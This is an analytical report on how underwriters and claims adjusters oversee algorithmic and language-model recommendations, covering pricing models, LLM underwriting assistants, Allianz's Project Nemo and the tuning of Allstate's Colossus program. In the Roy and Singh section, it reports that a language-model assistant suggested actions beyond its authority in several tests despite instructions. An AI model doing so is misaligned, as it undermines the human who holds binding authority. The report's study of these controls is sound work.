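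The main argument for letting an underwriter depart from the model's price is that she may have information the model lacks. Suppose a bakery has just installed sprinklers and replaced its old ovens, but the model still uses last year's inspection. An underwriter who has spoken to the owner has good reason to charge less. Language models can now extract some such facts from letters and reports, which may reduce her advantage, but someone still has to find out the facts that nobody has written down.

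Unusual risks are another argument for letting underwriters depart from a model's price. If a model's training data include only four companies that store hydrogen, its price for a fifth will be based largely on businesses that differ from it in important ways. In a 2019 study quoted by Larzelere, McKinsey warned that model-driven prices sometimes give too much weight to particular inputs, and recommended using the prices as guidance and allowing departures. McKinsey advises insurers on such matters, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the concern is reasonable.

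However, the audit suggests that underwriters with the same information can set very different prices, so much of what feels like insight into a particular customer may be noise. Discretion also lets underwriters respond to pressure. If a broker says that a rival has quoted $45,000 for a policy priced at $50,000, an underwriter with a sales target may grant the full 10% reduction and find a reason for it afterwards. She would then mostly adjust the model's prices downward, which would add bias as well as noise.

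An underwriter's judgment, given limited weight, can be useful even if she is much less accurate than the model. Suppose both are right on average, the model's typical error is 20%, hers is 40%, and their errors are unrelated. The table shows the error of a price that combines their estimates.

| Weight on the underwriter's price | Typical error |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One fifth | 18% |
| Half | 22% |
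| All | 40% |

With a weight of one fifth, an underwriter who thinks the premium should be 50% higher would raise it by 10%. This is a good argument for letting underwriters adjust a price within a narrow range. It also supports the proposal by Insurance Thought Leadership that algorithms suggest a range and a person makes the final choice, which would at least prevent the most extreme quotes. But a fixed range works badly when the underwriter knows a decisive fact. If the bakery's new ovens are faulty, she should be able to refuse the risk, whatever price the model gives.

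### What underwriters do with recommendations they distrust

Only 43% of underwriters trust and regularly accept automated recommendations, according to *Insurance leaders optimistic about AI’s impact on underwriting quality and fraud reduction*, a Capgemini press release carried by wallstreet-online. Capgemini says they hesitate because the tools seem too complex (67%) and because they worry about the integrity of the data (59%). Among executives, 62% said that AI and machine learning were improving underwriting quality and reducing fraud. Capgemini sells consulting and technology services to insurers, and it presents the underwriters' reluctance as something for insurers to overcome, though it could equally be a sensible response to poor data.

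The 43% figure also combines trust with acceptance, which don't always go together. Larzelere's survey, for a master's thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, separates them. He sent it to 77 professional contacts who worked or had worked in commercial casualty insurance, which mainly covers businesses' liability to others. He analysed responses from 46 underwriters, 28 of whom already used tools built on predictive models.

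| Answers from the 28 users | Number |
|---|---|
| Could always override the model | 10 |
| Could sometimes override it | 17 |
| Could never override it | 1 |
| Had used a result they disagreed with | 24 |
| Underwrote risks as they had before | 13 |
| Underwrote less because they would have to follow the model | 7 |

Nearly all the underwriters had some authority to override, yet 24 had gone along with a result they thought was wrong. Larzelere concludes that underwriters "often acquiesced", but the question was only whether this had ever happened, so the answers don't show how often it did.

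Underwriters who had used a result they disagreed with gave reasons including company guidelines and a lack of confidence in their own view. One underwriter with 25 years' experience deferred because she did not know enough about claims in a particular state, which seems a good reason to follow a model. The survey also listed lack of time to request an exception, which would be a much worse reason. Two thirds of those who had deferred said that doing so frustrated them.

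The seven who now underwrite less are a more serious concern. An insurer that keeps a person in charge of the decision expects her to examine the risk and notice what the model missed. An underwriter who expects to lose any disagreement with the model has little reason to do this. Only one of the 28 said that overriding was never possible, so at least six of the seven had formal authority to override the model but did not expect it to matter. Some may have been right. Larzelere had worked for an insurer with rigid rules where, he says, appeals against the model were essentially futile.

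Larzelere discloses that this experience left him resentful of such models, and he recruited people he knew, so the results may not represent underwriters in general. Still, 24 of 28 had deferred, which suggests that experienced professionals don't simply ignore software. Resistance may be stronger elsewhere. *Managers versus Machines* (Carter and Hersh, 2020) describes work with a large bank to predict how loans would perform, in which most of the managers who saw the algorithm's insights did not change their beliefs. But a manager who keeps her opinion may still follow the recommendation, as most of Larzelere's underwriters did.

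### Comparing overrides with later claims

The Larzelere and Capgemini surveys provide some evidence about how underwriters respond to models. They don't show whether the underwriters or the models were right, because neither survey matched underwriters' decisions with the losses that followed.

An insurer could investigate this with its own records. Suppose its model sets a premium of $50,000 and expects claims of $30,000 on each of 200 similar policies. Underwriters reduce the premium by 10% on 100 of them. If claims on those 100 policies average $27,000, the underwriters recognised better risks and the reductions were justified. If claims average $30,000, the underwriters gave away

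100 × $5,000 = $500,000

without identifying any difference in risk. Some of the reductions might still have paid for themselves by winning customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere, so the insurer would also need to know how many would have bought at the full price.

Refused applicants file no claims, so to learn whether the refusals were sound, the insurer would have to accept a random sample of the applicants its underwriters wanted to reject and pay their claims.

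It would also need many more than 200 policies. The difference between justified and unjustified reductions in this example is $3,000 per policy, but a single $2 million liability claim would raise the average for its group of 100 by $20,000 per policy.

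## Language-model assistants that stop before the binding decision

A pricing model gives an underwriter a number. A large language model, the type of software behind chatbots, can also read the application, look up the insurer's guidelines, recommend a decision and give reasons for it. In some designs from 2026, the software stops there because only the underwriter can bind the policy, which commits the insurer to cover the risk.

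### A second model that criticises the first

*Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes a system of this kind for small and medium-sized businesses. The software gathers the application documents and finds the relevant passages of the insurer's manual. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then lists the risks, checks them against the manual, calculates a preliminary premium and drafts a recommendation. In one example, a restaurant's application reports no alcohol sales, but the attached menu includes a full bar. The model overlooks the menu and recommends a policy at the standard rate.

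The same model then acts as a critic, with different instructions. It must check every stated fact against the file, look for guideline violations and try at least one hypothetical scenario. In this example it finds the cocktails, and the system revises the draft once to make the policy conditional on an explanation of the alcohol sales. The system then passes the draft to the underwriter with reasons and sources. She can ask questions in a chat window before she accepts, changes or overrides the recommendation.

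The output has three parts: a recommendation (bind, decline or refer), the supporting facts, and flags for anything unresolved. It has no field that could issue a policy, and the model's tools can read data but not change them. These restrictions are sensible because instructions alone did not always work. Roy and Singh told the model not to issue binding decisions, but in 25 tests of its limits, the version without the critic suggested actions beyond its authority seven times, while the version with the critic never did.

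They also tested both versions on 500 underwriting cases.

| Result | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the reference answer | 92% | 96% |
| The same, for the 150 complex cases | 85% | 93% |
| Cases with unsupported statements | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Risky businesses wrongly accepted | 18 | 5 |
| Typical processing time | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |

An unsupported statement might be that a building has a monitored alarm when the file mentions none. Some unsupported statements remained when the critic was used, but Roy and Singh judged them all to be minor. Errors fell from about 40 to 20, with most of the reduction in the harder cases.

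Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. An error rate of 11.3% in 500 cases would be 56.5 cases, which is not a whole number. Human accuracy is 100% in one comparison, because experts set the right answers, but 98% for complex cases in another. The direction of the results seems more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Where the test cases came from

The cases came from Snorkel AI, a company that supplies data for developing and testing AI. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same collection. The applicants are fictional companies, and another language model, GPT-4.1, plays the underwriter who asks for help. Its instructions limit it to two facts about the applicant per reply, so that the assistant has to ask good questions. Snorkel AI's *Building the benchmark* (2025) describes this character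 as a junior underwriter.

Qualified underwriters helped make the collection realistic by reviewing the tasks and conversations and suggesting changes to the fictional insurer's rules. But they were judging the test materials, so their involvement doesn't show how an underwriter would use the assistant's advice.

The tasks also differ from the decisions that Roy and Singh report. Dsouza and colleagues list six tasks, such as classifying a business, choosing a deductible and checking whether the insurer wants this type of customer. None requires a final decision to bind. The applicant files contain basic facts such as revenue, payroll and location, but no menus or inspection reports. Roy and Singh may have added documents and reference decisions of their own, but they don't explain how.

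Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered about 90% of the tasks correctly in Snorkel's own test, close to the 92% that Roy and Singh found without the critic. But the two best models' results fell by roughly 20% when they had to get the same task right four times in a row. An underwriter who runs the same file again may therefore get a different recommendation, which would not happen with an ordinary pricing algorithm.

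Roy and Singh report that an underwriter needed two hours to assess a case by hand and 5 to 10 minutes to review and adjust the software's version. Assessing all 500 cases by hand would take about 1,000 hours, but they don't say how many underwriters took part or how experienced they were. They list the override rate among their measures but give no figure for it, and they don't report how accurate the decisions were after human review. The 96% therefore describes the software alone, and nobody knows whether underwriters would have corrected the 20 errors or changed some of the 480 correct answers to wrong ones.

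### Refusals that no underwriter reads

Other designs involve a person in only some cases. Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, tested software that accepts or rejects small businesses on its own and refers only unclear cases to an underwriter. They generated a 143-page guidebook for a fictional insurer and 635 applications from 127 kinds of business.

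The system has three components. One compares the application with the guidebook, another searches for missing facts, and the third combines facts when a rule requires it. Suppose a shop occupies 14,000 square feet and uses half of it for groceries, while the guidebook allows less than 5,000 square feet of grocery space. The software must calculate that the grocery area is 7,000 square feet before it can reject the application.

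With the stronger of two language models, this system got 86.5% of the decisions right, compared with 77.6% for a single model working alone. It was slightly worse at detecting a single obvious violation (81.9% against 84.3%) but much better at recognising when there was too little information to decide. In 127 applications, the decisive fact was missing and could not be found, so the right answer was to refer the case. The three-component system got 84.3% of these right, compared with 56.7% for the single model.

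This still leaves about 20 applications that the system decided without the necessary information. An underwriter could have asked the applicant for the missing fact, but the system failed to refer these cases to her.

The correct decision for 345 of the 635 applications was rejection, and the software would issue most of those rejections without anyone reading the file. Some health insurers, by contrast, prefer to automate only approvals. Richardson and colleagues write that people would keep authority over "nuanced or high-impact decisions", but a rejection may have a high impact on a small business even when the case is simple for the software to decide. Students checked the test data and the outputs, and the study reports no trial with working underwriters.

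### A courier company marked "decline"

In *Governing the Edge* (Singh and Bhowmick, 2026), many cases go to a person because of fixed rules. Six of the ten rules are hard stops, which ordinary code applies without using a language model. One covers fleets of more than 20 vehicles, and another covers any driver with two or more major violations in three years. An application that breaks a hard-stop rule goes to an underwriter before the software calculates a price.

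The other four rules only produce warnings, which lower a confidence score. The score is a weighted average of three parts, which Singh and Bhowmick call intra-agent, inter-agent and governance. If these were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the result would be

0.40 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.79.

Any case that scores below 0.80 goes to an underwriter. If the governance part were 0.7 instead, the score would be about 0.82 and the software would decide the case without a human.

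The paper follows one application. Speedy Couriers, a fictional Chicago company, wants to insure three vans. Its main driver was caught driving under the influence in 2021, was cited for reckless driving in 2022 and caused an accident in 2023. A language model reads the application and records three major violations. The code stops the process because the limit is two. The underwriter then receives the broken rule, the risk ratings, explanations from the software's components, a log of what they did and a recommended action, "DECLINE".

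The hard stop was useful here because a single language model that read the same application missed the violations and quoted a premium of $5,200. Singh and Bhowmick's system correctly handled all six hard-stop scenarios, one more than the single model. Over all 20 scenarios, however, the system scored 70% and the single model 75%, a difference of one case. The system correctly handled only two of the four scenarios that it should have escalated for low confidence. One expert set all the correct answers, which is a weak standard because underwriters often disagree about the same file.

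The recommendation to decline is also questionable. The software's entry for the broken rule flags the driver for exclusion, which suggests that the insurer could instead cover the vans on condition that someone else drives them. The underwriter is free to offer this, but the software has prepared only the refusal. Its pricing and coverage components never ran, so she would have to work out the terms herself.

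She might also want to check the dates. The paper doesn't give the date of Speedy Couriers' application. If the rule covers the three years before an application, at most the 2023 accident would count for a company applying in 2026, and the rule would not apply. The code can't detect this because it uses only the number of violations.

The log records a search of the driver's official record, but in this prototype the search returns invented data, and the hard-stop rule doesn't use the result. Singh and Bhowmick acknowledge this and plan to connect the rules to verified records. Until then, an underwriter who saw the search in the log could easily think it had confirmed the violations.

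### Power to bind and independent judgment

Roy and Singh call their system "decision-negative", meaning that it can't make a binding decision, and write of "the independent judgment preserved by the decision-negative design". Whether the software can issue a policy is a separate question from whether the underwriter judges independently. An engineer can answer the first by examining the software's code and permissions, but answering the second requires observing what the underwriter does with the recommendation.

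The financial case for the system makes it harder for underwriters to judge independently. Roy and Singh estimate that it saves $60 to $75 of labour per case, while the critic adds only $0.26 in computing costs. The saving comes from replacing a two-hour assessment with a short review. An underwriter who read the whole file and formed her own opinion first would spend much of that time again.

Roy and Singh recognise the danger of automation bias. They recommend regular audits that compare how often underwriters accept recommendations with how often the recommendations are right. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 960 are right, and underwriters accept 995. They have overridden only five, so they must have accepted at least

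40 − 5 = 35

wrong ones. That would be strong evidence of over-reliance. But an acceptance rate of exactly 96% would prove little, because overrides can spoil right answers as well as repair wrong ones.

An insurer could withhold the recommendation on a random sample of files until the underwriter had recorded her own decision. It could then see how often the recommendation changed her mind and whether she was right to change it. Only the sampled files would take extra time. None of the three underwriting papers reports a test like this.

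### What a drafted rationale may do to its reader

A good rationale could improve an underwriter's judgment. If it cites the page of the menu that lists cocktails, she can confirm in seconds a problem she might have missed in a long file. The drafts in Roy and Singh's test also contained more of the relevant evidence than the manual assessments did (91% against 62%).

Checking what a draft includes is easier than noticing what it leaves out. In one of Roy and Singh's cases, a business had a daycare centre on its premises, which should have triggered a special rule. Neither the drafting model nor the critic fully detected this. An underwriter could check every source in the rationale, find them all accurate and still miss the daycare. Even with the critic, 12% of the drafts omitted at least one important risk factor.

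Some errors are hard to spot because they sound normal. Dsouza and colleagues found that two smaller models, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, recommended products that the fictional insurer did not sell in 58% to 66% of product-recommendation tasks. All of these products were common elsewhere in the industry. An experienced underwriter would see nothing strange in a suggestion of equipment breakdown cover, and a junior one might not know which products the company offers.

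The models also made more mistakes when the insurer's rules led to an unexpected answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right almost every time on the least surprising tasks and 66% of the time on the most surprising ones. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell only from 92% to 88%. At least with weaker models, mistakes seem most common where an underwriter's general experience is also least likely to help her.

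A convincing explanation is therefore limited evidence that the decision is right. Richardson and colleagues compared the wording of the software's explanations with the correct reasons, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. Their system averaged 0.78 and the single model 0.71. They warn that these scores measure similarity of meaning, not correctness. An explanation that put the shop's grocery area at 4,000 square feet instead of 7,000 might still read much like the correct one.

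A recommendation at the top of the page could also change the reader's question. If the underwriter reviewing the courier company sees "DECLINE" first, she may check whether the driver's record is really that bad, when she might otherwise have asked on what terms the company would be insurable. This risk seems plausible, but these papers provide no evidence of its size. Singh and Bhowmick could reduce it by having the package list the available choices, including a driver exclusion, without selecting one.

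Shared drafts might also reduce noise among underwriters, but they could lead more of them to make the same mistakes.

### Project Nemo and spoiled food

Allianz uses this general kind of language-model software for small claims in Australia. When a storm cuts the power, many households lose the food in their refrigerators at once. Home insurance typically covers the loss, but these claims used to wait while employees dealt with more serious damage. Allianz launched Project Nemo in July 2025 to process food-spoilage claims of up to 500 Australian dollars.

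Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* gives the example of Laura, a customer in Adelaide who claims $250 after a 20-hour power cut. Nemo has seven components, which the company calls agents:

| Component | Task |
|---|---|
| Planner | Starts and coordinates the work |
| Cyber | Oversees data security |
| Coverage | Checks that the policy covers spoiled food |
| Weather | Looks for a weather event that matches the claim |
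| Fraud | Looks for signs of fraud |
| Payout | Calculates the payment |
| Audit | Reviews the process and writes a summary for an employee |

The employee then makes the payment decision. According to Allianz, the process takes less than five minutes, from Laura filing her claim to the final human review. Maria Janssen, an Allianz executive, says "payout decisions are never automated".

Allianz doesn't say how long employees spend on a claim or how often they disagree with the software. Its *For People. For Pets. For Trust* adds that experienced claims handlers examine potential rejections and that employees are trained to challenge the AI. The claims where a mistake would hurt the customer therefore get the most human attention. A quicker look at the payments may be reasonable, since a thorough investigation could cost more than Laura's food.

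Managers also have dashboards that compare the software's outputs with actual claim outcomes, but Allianz doesn't publish the results. If "outcome" means the employee's decision, an employee who approved every output without reading it would produce perfect agreement. To detect errors, someone would have to reassess a sample of claims independently.

The main published result, reported by Allianz itself, is an 80% reduction in processing and settlement time. One company account gives the original time as "four days or more" and another as around seven days. Allianz Australia (2026), announcing an industry award, more cautiously describes the system as "piloted in Australia" and says it "has the potential" to cut times by around 80%. Faster payment is plausible because simple claims no longer wait behind complicated ones, but it is not evidence that the payments were correct or that the employees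 improved them.

Allianz also uses "human in the loop" for quite different arrangements. In a group-wide statement, it says that employees "remain the final decisionmakers" and can always overrule the AI. Yet it also reports that it fully automated 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims in 2025, with employees checking samples and handling complaints. By the company's account, it may therefore pay a German pet claim that no employee has seen, whereas a person decides whether to pay for Laura's food.

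## Allstate's adjusters and the Colossus injury valuation program

An Allianz employee who approves a claim for spoiled food can check roughly what the food cost. An adjuster who settles an injury claim after a car crash can check only the special damages this way, such as medical bills and lost wages. General damages, which compensate for pain and for activities the person can no longer do, have no receipts. Adjusters' valuations of them can therefore vary widely, like the noise that Kahneman and his co-authors found between claims adjusters, whose median difference was 43%.

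Colossus is a program that recommends a settlement range for injury claims. Bartelme (2012), in *Insider Tells How Some Insurance Companies Rig The System*, traces it to an Australian insurer in the 1980s. The insurer's claim costs were growing by 14% a year, and its payments for similar claims varied by more than 80%. Programmers studied how its best adjusters made decisions and wrote rules to imitate them. Allstate, one of the largest US car insurers, began using the program in the mid-1990s.

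### From medical records to a settlement range

The adjuster first collects the claimant's medical records and chooses from about 600 injury codes. She then enters the treatment, including visits to each kind of specialist, tests, medication and time in hospital. She also enters a prognosis, such as whether the injury has healed or will need more treatment.

About 10,000 rules convert these answers into severity points, from zero to hundreds of thousands for the most serious injuries. A curve for the local region then converts the points into dollars. The Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010) describes these steps in an agreement between Allstate and state regulators.

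Colossus puts a value only on general damages. The adjuster enters the special damages herself, along with the claimant's share of the blame for the crash, and the program does the arithmetic. Suppose it values a neck injury at $8,000, the claimant has $3,000 in medical bills and $1,000 in lost wages, and the adjuster considers him 10% at fault. The recommendation is

($8,000 + $3,000 + $1,000) × 0.90 = $10,800.

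The top of the range is $10,800, and the bottom is usually 20% lower, in this case $8,640. If a different prognosis code raised the general damages to $11,000, the top would rise to $13,500. The adjuster's reading of the medical records therefore strongly affects the value, even though the program calculates it.

At Allstate, an experienced claims employee called an evaluation consultant reviews the claim, discusses it with the adjuster, and sets an "evaluation range" before anyone negotiates. The consultant considers the Colossus value but can choose a different one. The adjuster then negotiates within the consultant's range unless new information changes the value.

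### Tuning with past settlements

*Low Ball* (Romano and Hunter, 2012) describes how an insurer "tunes" Colossus by deciding how many dollars the severity points are worth. Mark Romano was Allstate's leading Colossus expert before joining the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group where Robert Hunter was insurance director.

When an insurer first installs the program, experienced adjusters agree on values for a set of hypothetical injuries. The insurer also runs a sample of settled claims through Colossus and compares the recommendations with what it actually paid. It later repeats this comparison with newer settlements. Allstate did so about every 12 to 18 months in each of its tuning regions, of which it had 119 by 2010. The main measure is

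payment rate = total paid ÷ total recommended.

A rate of 1.00 means payments and recommendations match on average. Under the procedure it agreed on with regulators in 2010, Allstate generally adjusts the curve if the rate is below 0.98 or above 1.02.

Colossus's recommendations depend on which settlements the insurer uses to tune it. Suppose Colossus recommends $10,000 for each of ten similar injuries, and adjusters settle six of the claims for $9,000, two for $11,000 and two for $18,000. The insurer can tune the program with all ten settlements or leave out the two highest.

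| | All ten settlements | Without the two highest |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid | $112,000 | $76,000 |
| Total recommended | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| Payment rate | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| New recommendation | $11,200 | $9,500 |

The adjusters who paid $18,000 were free to depart from the program's recommendation, and those two claimants kept the money. But if the insurer leaves their settlements out of the data used to set recommendations, the program recommends $1,700 less for the next person with the same injury. The insurer can therefore lower recommendations before adjusters see a claim, even if every adjuster remains free to override them.

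An insurer can have good reasons to leave out a high settlement. If it paid $18,000 because its customer had been driving drunk, the payment is a poor measure of the injury's value. Allstate's 2010 procedure excludes some low payments, such as those no larger than the special damages, and some high ones, such as those that reach the policy limit. Staff then review payments at least 50% above or below the top of the Colossus range. They may remove these claims only if something outside the program significantly influenced the payment. The rule is reasonable, but it relies on staff correctly judging why a colleague paid more.

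Recommendations can also fall without anyone removing a claim. Romano and Hunter object that insurers compare payments with the top of the range. If the range is $8,000 to $10,000 and adjusters always settle in the middle, at $9,000, the payment rate is 0.90, so the insurer lowers the range to $7,200 to $9,000. Settling in the middle of the new range would then reduce payments to $8,100. The fall would stop if adjusters kept paying $9,000 regardless of the recommendation, so the outcome depends on how much the program influences them.

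An insurer could also lower the values deliberately. If it aimed for a payment rate of 1.25 instead of 1.00, the recommendations would be 1 ÷ 1.25 = 80% of what it had been paying. Rob Dietz, a former adjuster at the insurer Farmers, told Bartelme about a session around 2000 in which he and other experienced adjusters agreed on fair values for a sample of claims. The person running the session then said that the company would reduce those values by 20%.

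### What adjusters did with the recommendation

Courts have treated departures from Colossus as a sign that adjusters used their own judgment. Claims Journal's *When Using Colossus Independent Judgment Is a Must* (2013) describes two lawsuits that accused Allstate of bad faith, which broadly means handling a claim unreasonably or dishonestly. In the first, *Kosierowski v. Allstate* (1999), Colossus initially valued the claim at $11,624 to $13,824. The adjuster thought it was worth $50,000 to $60,000 and offered $50,000 the same day. He later raised the offer to $80,000. The claimant accepted but continued to sue for bad faith. The court found that the adjuster had not relied exclusively on the program, so its alleged faults were irrelevant.

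In *Milhone v. Allstate* (2003), the adjuster made one offer below the recommended range, one within it and a final one above it. The court again found that the program had not bound him.

These cases show that Allstate's adjusters could depart from the program, sometimes by a lot, but the cases are weak evidence of what usually happened. Claims Journal notes that most settlements will fall within the program's range, including many where the adjuster honestly agrees with it. It advises adjusters to record their reasoning in the file to demonstrate independence. Such notes could help a court, but an adjuster could also write them after simply accepting the program's figure.

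Two days after the first valuation in *Kosierowski*, Allstate ran Colossus again with different variables. The new range was $50,760 to $61,060, almost exactly the adjuster's own estimate. The new information may have been more accurate, but adjusters could also learn which answers would produce the value they wanted.

Romano and Hunter quote a sales paper from the Insurance Services Office, which sold a rival program. The company said that Colossus saved insurers about 20% in trials, but that savings later fell to between 1% and 7% as adjusters learned to "outsmart" it. It offered to stop this with software that recorded every attempt and could alert a supervisor. The company had a commercial reason to criticise Colossus, but the behaviour it described is plausible. An adjuster who changes her answers to get a higher range has effectively overridden the program, but the settlement is recorded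 as complying with it.

Insurers could influence the answers in the other direction. Romano and Hunter give the example of a doctor who diagnoses a herniated disc in the neck. An adjuster trained to look for evidence that the disc is compressing the spine may find none and enter a soft tissue injury instead, which produces a much lower recommendation.

Adjusters also had reasons to stay close to the program's values. An internal Allstate document quoted by Romano and Hunter set a goal for an adjuster's average settlement to equal the amount from the company's evaluation process. Adjusters could pay more than the top of the Colossus range within their authority, but according to the document, they and the evaluation consultants "want to stay within the Colossus range or below in most cases." The same document put Colossus values about 20% below what Allstate's regions had been paying on average.

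Other insurers used Colossus differently. According to notes that the insurer Westfield made about other companies, Ohio Casualty let only a manager waive Colossus and tied Colossus goals to pay, while St. Paul left the decision to the adjuster. The notes are secondhand, but they suggest that the software was close to a rule at Ohio Casualty and only advice at St. Paul.

### The examination of Allstate

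Starting in March 2009, Florida, Illinois, Iowa and New York led an 18-month examination of Allstate's injury claims. It was the regulators' first multistate examination of how a national car and home insurer used software to handle claims. Examiners spent more than 8,500 hours on it, reviewed over a million pages and interviewed more than 40 current and former claims employees. Allstate supplied data on nearly two million injury claims.

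Regulators found that Allstate had not tuned Colossus consistently across its regions, but reported "no systemic underpayment of bodily injury claims", according to the New York State Insurance Department's *Allstate Agrees to $10 Million Regulatory Settlement over Bodily Injury Claims Handling* (2010).

Steven Nachman, a senior New York regulator, told CLM, an association of claims professionals, that regional managers had too much discretion over tuning and that some had left out important data such as jury verdicts. The agreement reports no evidence of improprieties in any particular selection of claims or tuning. Both accounts may be true if managers left out verdicts because Allstate lacked clear rules. But leaving out high verdicts, even innocently, could lower Colossus's later recommendations.

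According to the agreement, Allstate used Colossus on about half of its car injury claims and settled more than 90% of those within the evaluation range. The evaluation consultant sets that range, and the agreement doesn't record how often consultants departed from the program, so the 90% figure shouldn't be read as an acceptance rate for Colossus.

The regulators looked for a company-wide underpayment problem and did not find one, which is meaningful evidence in Allstate's favour, but they did not publish the calculations behind this conclusion. They had planned to review individual claim files if necessary and decided that it wasn't, so they made no finding about whether Allstate had paid any particular claim correctly. The claims data covered accidents from 1995 onwards on which Allstate had used Colossus, plus all injury claims it paid and closed in 2008, so the data didn't allow a direct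 comparison with payments before Colossus. Comparing the 2008 claims with and without Colossus could mislead because the two groups may have had different injuries.

Allstate agreed to pay $10 million without admitting or denying wrongdoing. The agreement describes the money as a fund to train state examiners to monitor claims software, though some reports call it a fine. None of it went to claimants. States that couldn't reserve the money for training could use it for other purposes, and Bartelme reports that South Carolina put its $235,166 into the state's general fund.

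### What Allstate had to change

Allstate promised not to require adjusters or consultants to settle claims "based solely" on the Colossus value. This protects their formal authority but leaves the company a good deal of control. For example, a rule requiring adjusters to consider the whole file and then stay within 5% of the program's value might not break the promise. The agreement also directs adjusters to rely on the consultant's range, so any real independence from Colossus depends largely on the consultant.

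The promise about incentives is less clear. The New York State Insurance Department told the public that Allstate would not reward adjusters for settling "at or near" the recommended value, but the agreement Allstate signed bans incentives for settling "above or below" it. If Colossus recommends $10,000, the agreement bans a bonus for settling at $8,000 but apparently allows one for settling at exactly $10,000. The allowed bonus would discourage an adjuster from correcting a recommendation that was too low, which is the main reason to have her make the decision.

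Allstate had to tell claimants by letter that it might use Colossus. The standard wording says that the program estimates the severity and value of an injury and that its recommendation is "only one factor among many". The letter does not include the recommendation or the codes the adjuster entered, so a claimant could not tell from it if, for example, the adjuster had wrongly recorded his injury as healed.

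Allstate's internal auditors had to check that staff entered data accurately, evaluation consultants reviewed files as required and managers followed the tuning procedure. For tuning, a head office manager had to recheck at least 10% of the claims that staff proposed to exclude. If a region's curve had not changed for two consecutive tuning periods, the head office would order a review of how staff evaluated claims there. Allstate also had to put its main injury claims practices into a single manual and record its reasons for rejecting any update to the software.

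The regulators could review Allstate's compliance each year. These checks would make careless or secret tuning harder, but they mostly test whether staff followed the procedure. If the curve were 20% too low and adjusters settled close to it, the payment rate would still be about 1.00 and the tuning could pass the audit. Detecting the error would require an independent estimate of what the claims were worth.

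### Romano's criticism and Allstate's position

The Consumer Federation of America (2014) makes a related objection. It says tuning is cumulative, so new procedures don't remove the effect of old mistakes, and to remove it Allstate would have to reinstall the program and retune it from the beginning. This claim is probably too strong, since adjusters who consistently paid more than the program recommended would gradually push the values up. But the objection is serious if adjusters treat the recommendations as a guide to fair value.

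The Federation also criticises the agreement for not covering the pay of managers above the adjusters and consultants. Romano says his own pay at Allstate's head office depended partly on the average size of claims. A manager with such an incentive could tune Colossus to recommend less without offering any adjuster a bonus. The Federation wants insurers to give claimants a copy of the Colossus report so that they can correct wrong codes.

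Allstate bought its Encompass business from the insurer CNA in 1999. Both companies used Colossus, but Romano told Bartelme that replacing CNA's tuning methods with Allstate's could reduce Encompass's payments by 57% around Charleston and by 18% in the rest of South Carolina. He said he met his target of saving $33 million over three years.

Allstate did not dispute this account when Bartelme asked, but replied that regulators had examined its tuning methods and found no violations of state law. If Romano's figures are right, they show how much tuning can matter, since the software was the same before and after. CNA might have been paying too much, so the figures don't show which values were fair. Romano is a valuable witness because he was describing his own work, but by then he was also campaigning against the practice.

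The examiners never interviewed Romano, which is a gap in the examination because he had been in charge of Allstate's tuning of Colossus. He told Bartelme that he contacted one of the examiners, who said it was too late because they had nearly finished.

Allstate says that Colossus provides only a recommendation and that adjusters consider other factors. In a statement quoted by Claims Journal, the company said the examination had confirmed that the technology "provides significant benefits to the public in increased objectivity and efficiency". The regulators endorsed the general idea. Nachman told the trade journalist Hemenway that there was nothing wrong with using such software, but added, "You just have to do it right."

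### The effect on payments and current use

The best-known figures on savings come from companies that sold the software. Computer Sciences Corporation, which sold Colossus, reported average savings of 19.8% in a presentation, and its predecessor projected that Allstate could save about $264 million on injury claims. Romano and Hunter found these figures in documents from *Hensley v. Computer Sciences Corporation*, a class action that insurers and software companies settled in 2009. In another document, the company's consultants were advised to replace the word "savings" with a vaguer term such as "consistency".

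Making payments more consistent would not by itself save the insurer money. If two adjusters would pay $8,000 and $12,000 for the same injury, a program that led both to pay $10,000 would leave the total unchanged. A program that led both to pay $8,000 would be just as consistent, but would cut the total by 20%. Whether that saving was fair would depend on what the injury was worth.

*Determinants of Total Compensation for Auto Bodily Injury Liability Under No-Fault* (Derrig and Weisberg, 2004) examines how investigation, negotiation and suspicion of fraud relate to settlements. It reports that fewer than 2% of car injury claims go through a full trial. Insurers therefore have few jury verdicts to check a program's values against. They rely mostly on settlements, which may already reflect the program's earlier recommendations.

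A convincing study of Colossus would randomly assign similar claims to adjusters with and without the program, then ask independent experts to value a sample without seeing the recommendation or the payment. Comparing the payments with the experts' valuations could distinguish a reduction in overpayment from a reduction in fair compensation. Comparing average payments before and after an insurer installed the program would not be enough, because medical costs and the mix of injuries also change.

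Many of the top car insurers still use Colossus for minor to moderate injuries, according to Nolo's *How the Colossus Computer Program Estimates Accident Settlement Values*, a legal guide updated in March 2024. DXC Technology now sells Colossus as an optional part of its claims system, according to its undated product page, *Assure Claims*. In April 2026, DXC also announced a separate AI claims assistant (*DXC Introduces New Assure Smart Apps to Accelerate Insurers' AI-Powered Transformation*, 2026).

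The agreement with Allstate expired on December 31, 2015, ending its special duties on tuning, audits and incentives. Soon after the settlement, Nachman said New York had begun preliminary examinations of other car insurers and might seek similar agreements with them. In 2014 the Consumer Federation of America complained that the NAIC did not appear to have taken further steps to correct the Allstate examination. State regulators can still investigate unfair claims handling under their general powers.

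The NAIC's more recent draft guide for examining insurers' AI covers override rates and reviewers' authority. It may not help much here, partly because Colossus relies on fixed rules and might not count as AI. Examiners can also learn little about tuning from override rates. In the earlier example, an examiner could see that two adjusters had paid $18,000 when the program recommended $10,000, and conclude that they were free to disagree. To find out why the next recommendation was $9,500, she would need the list of settlements the insurer had left out.

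## Health insurers' doctors and reviewers who approved algorithmic denials

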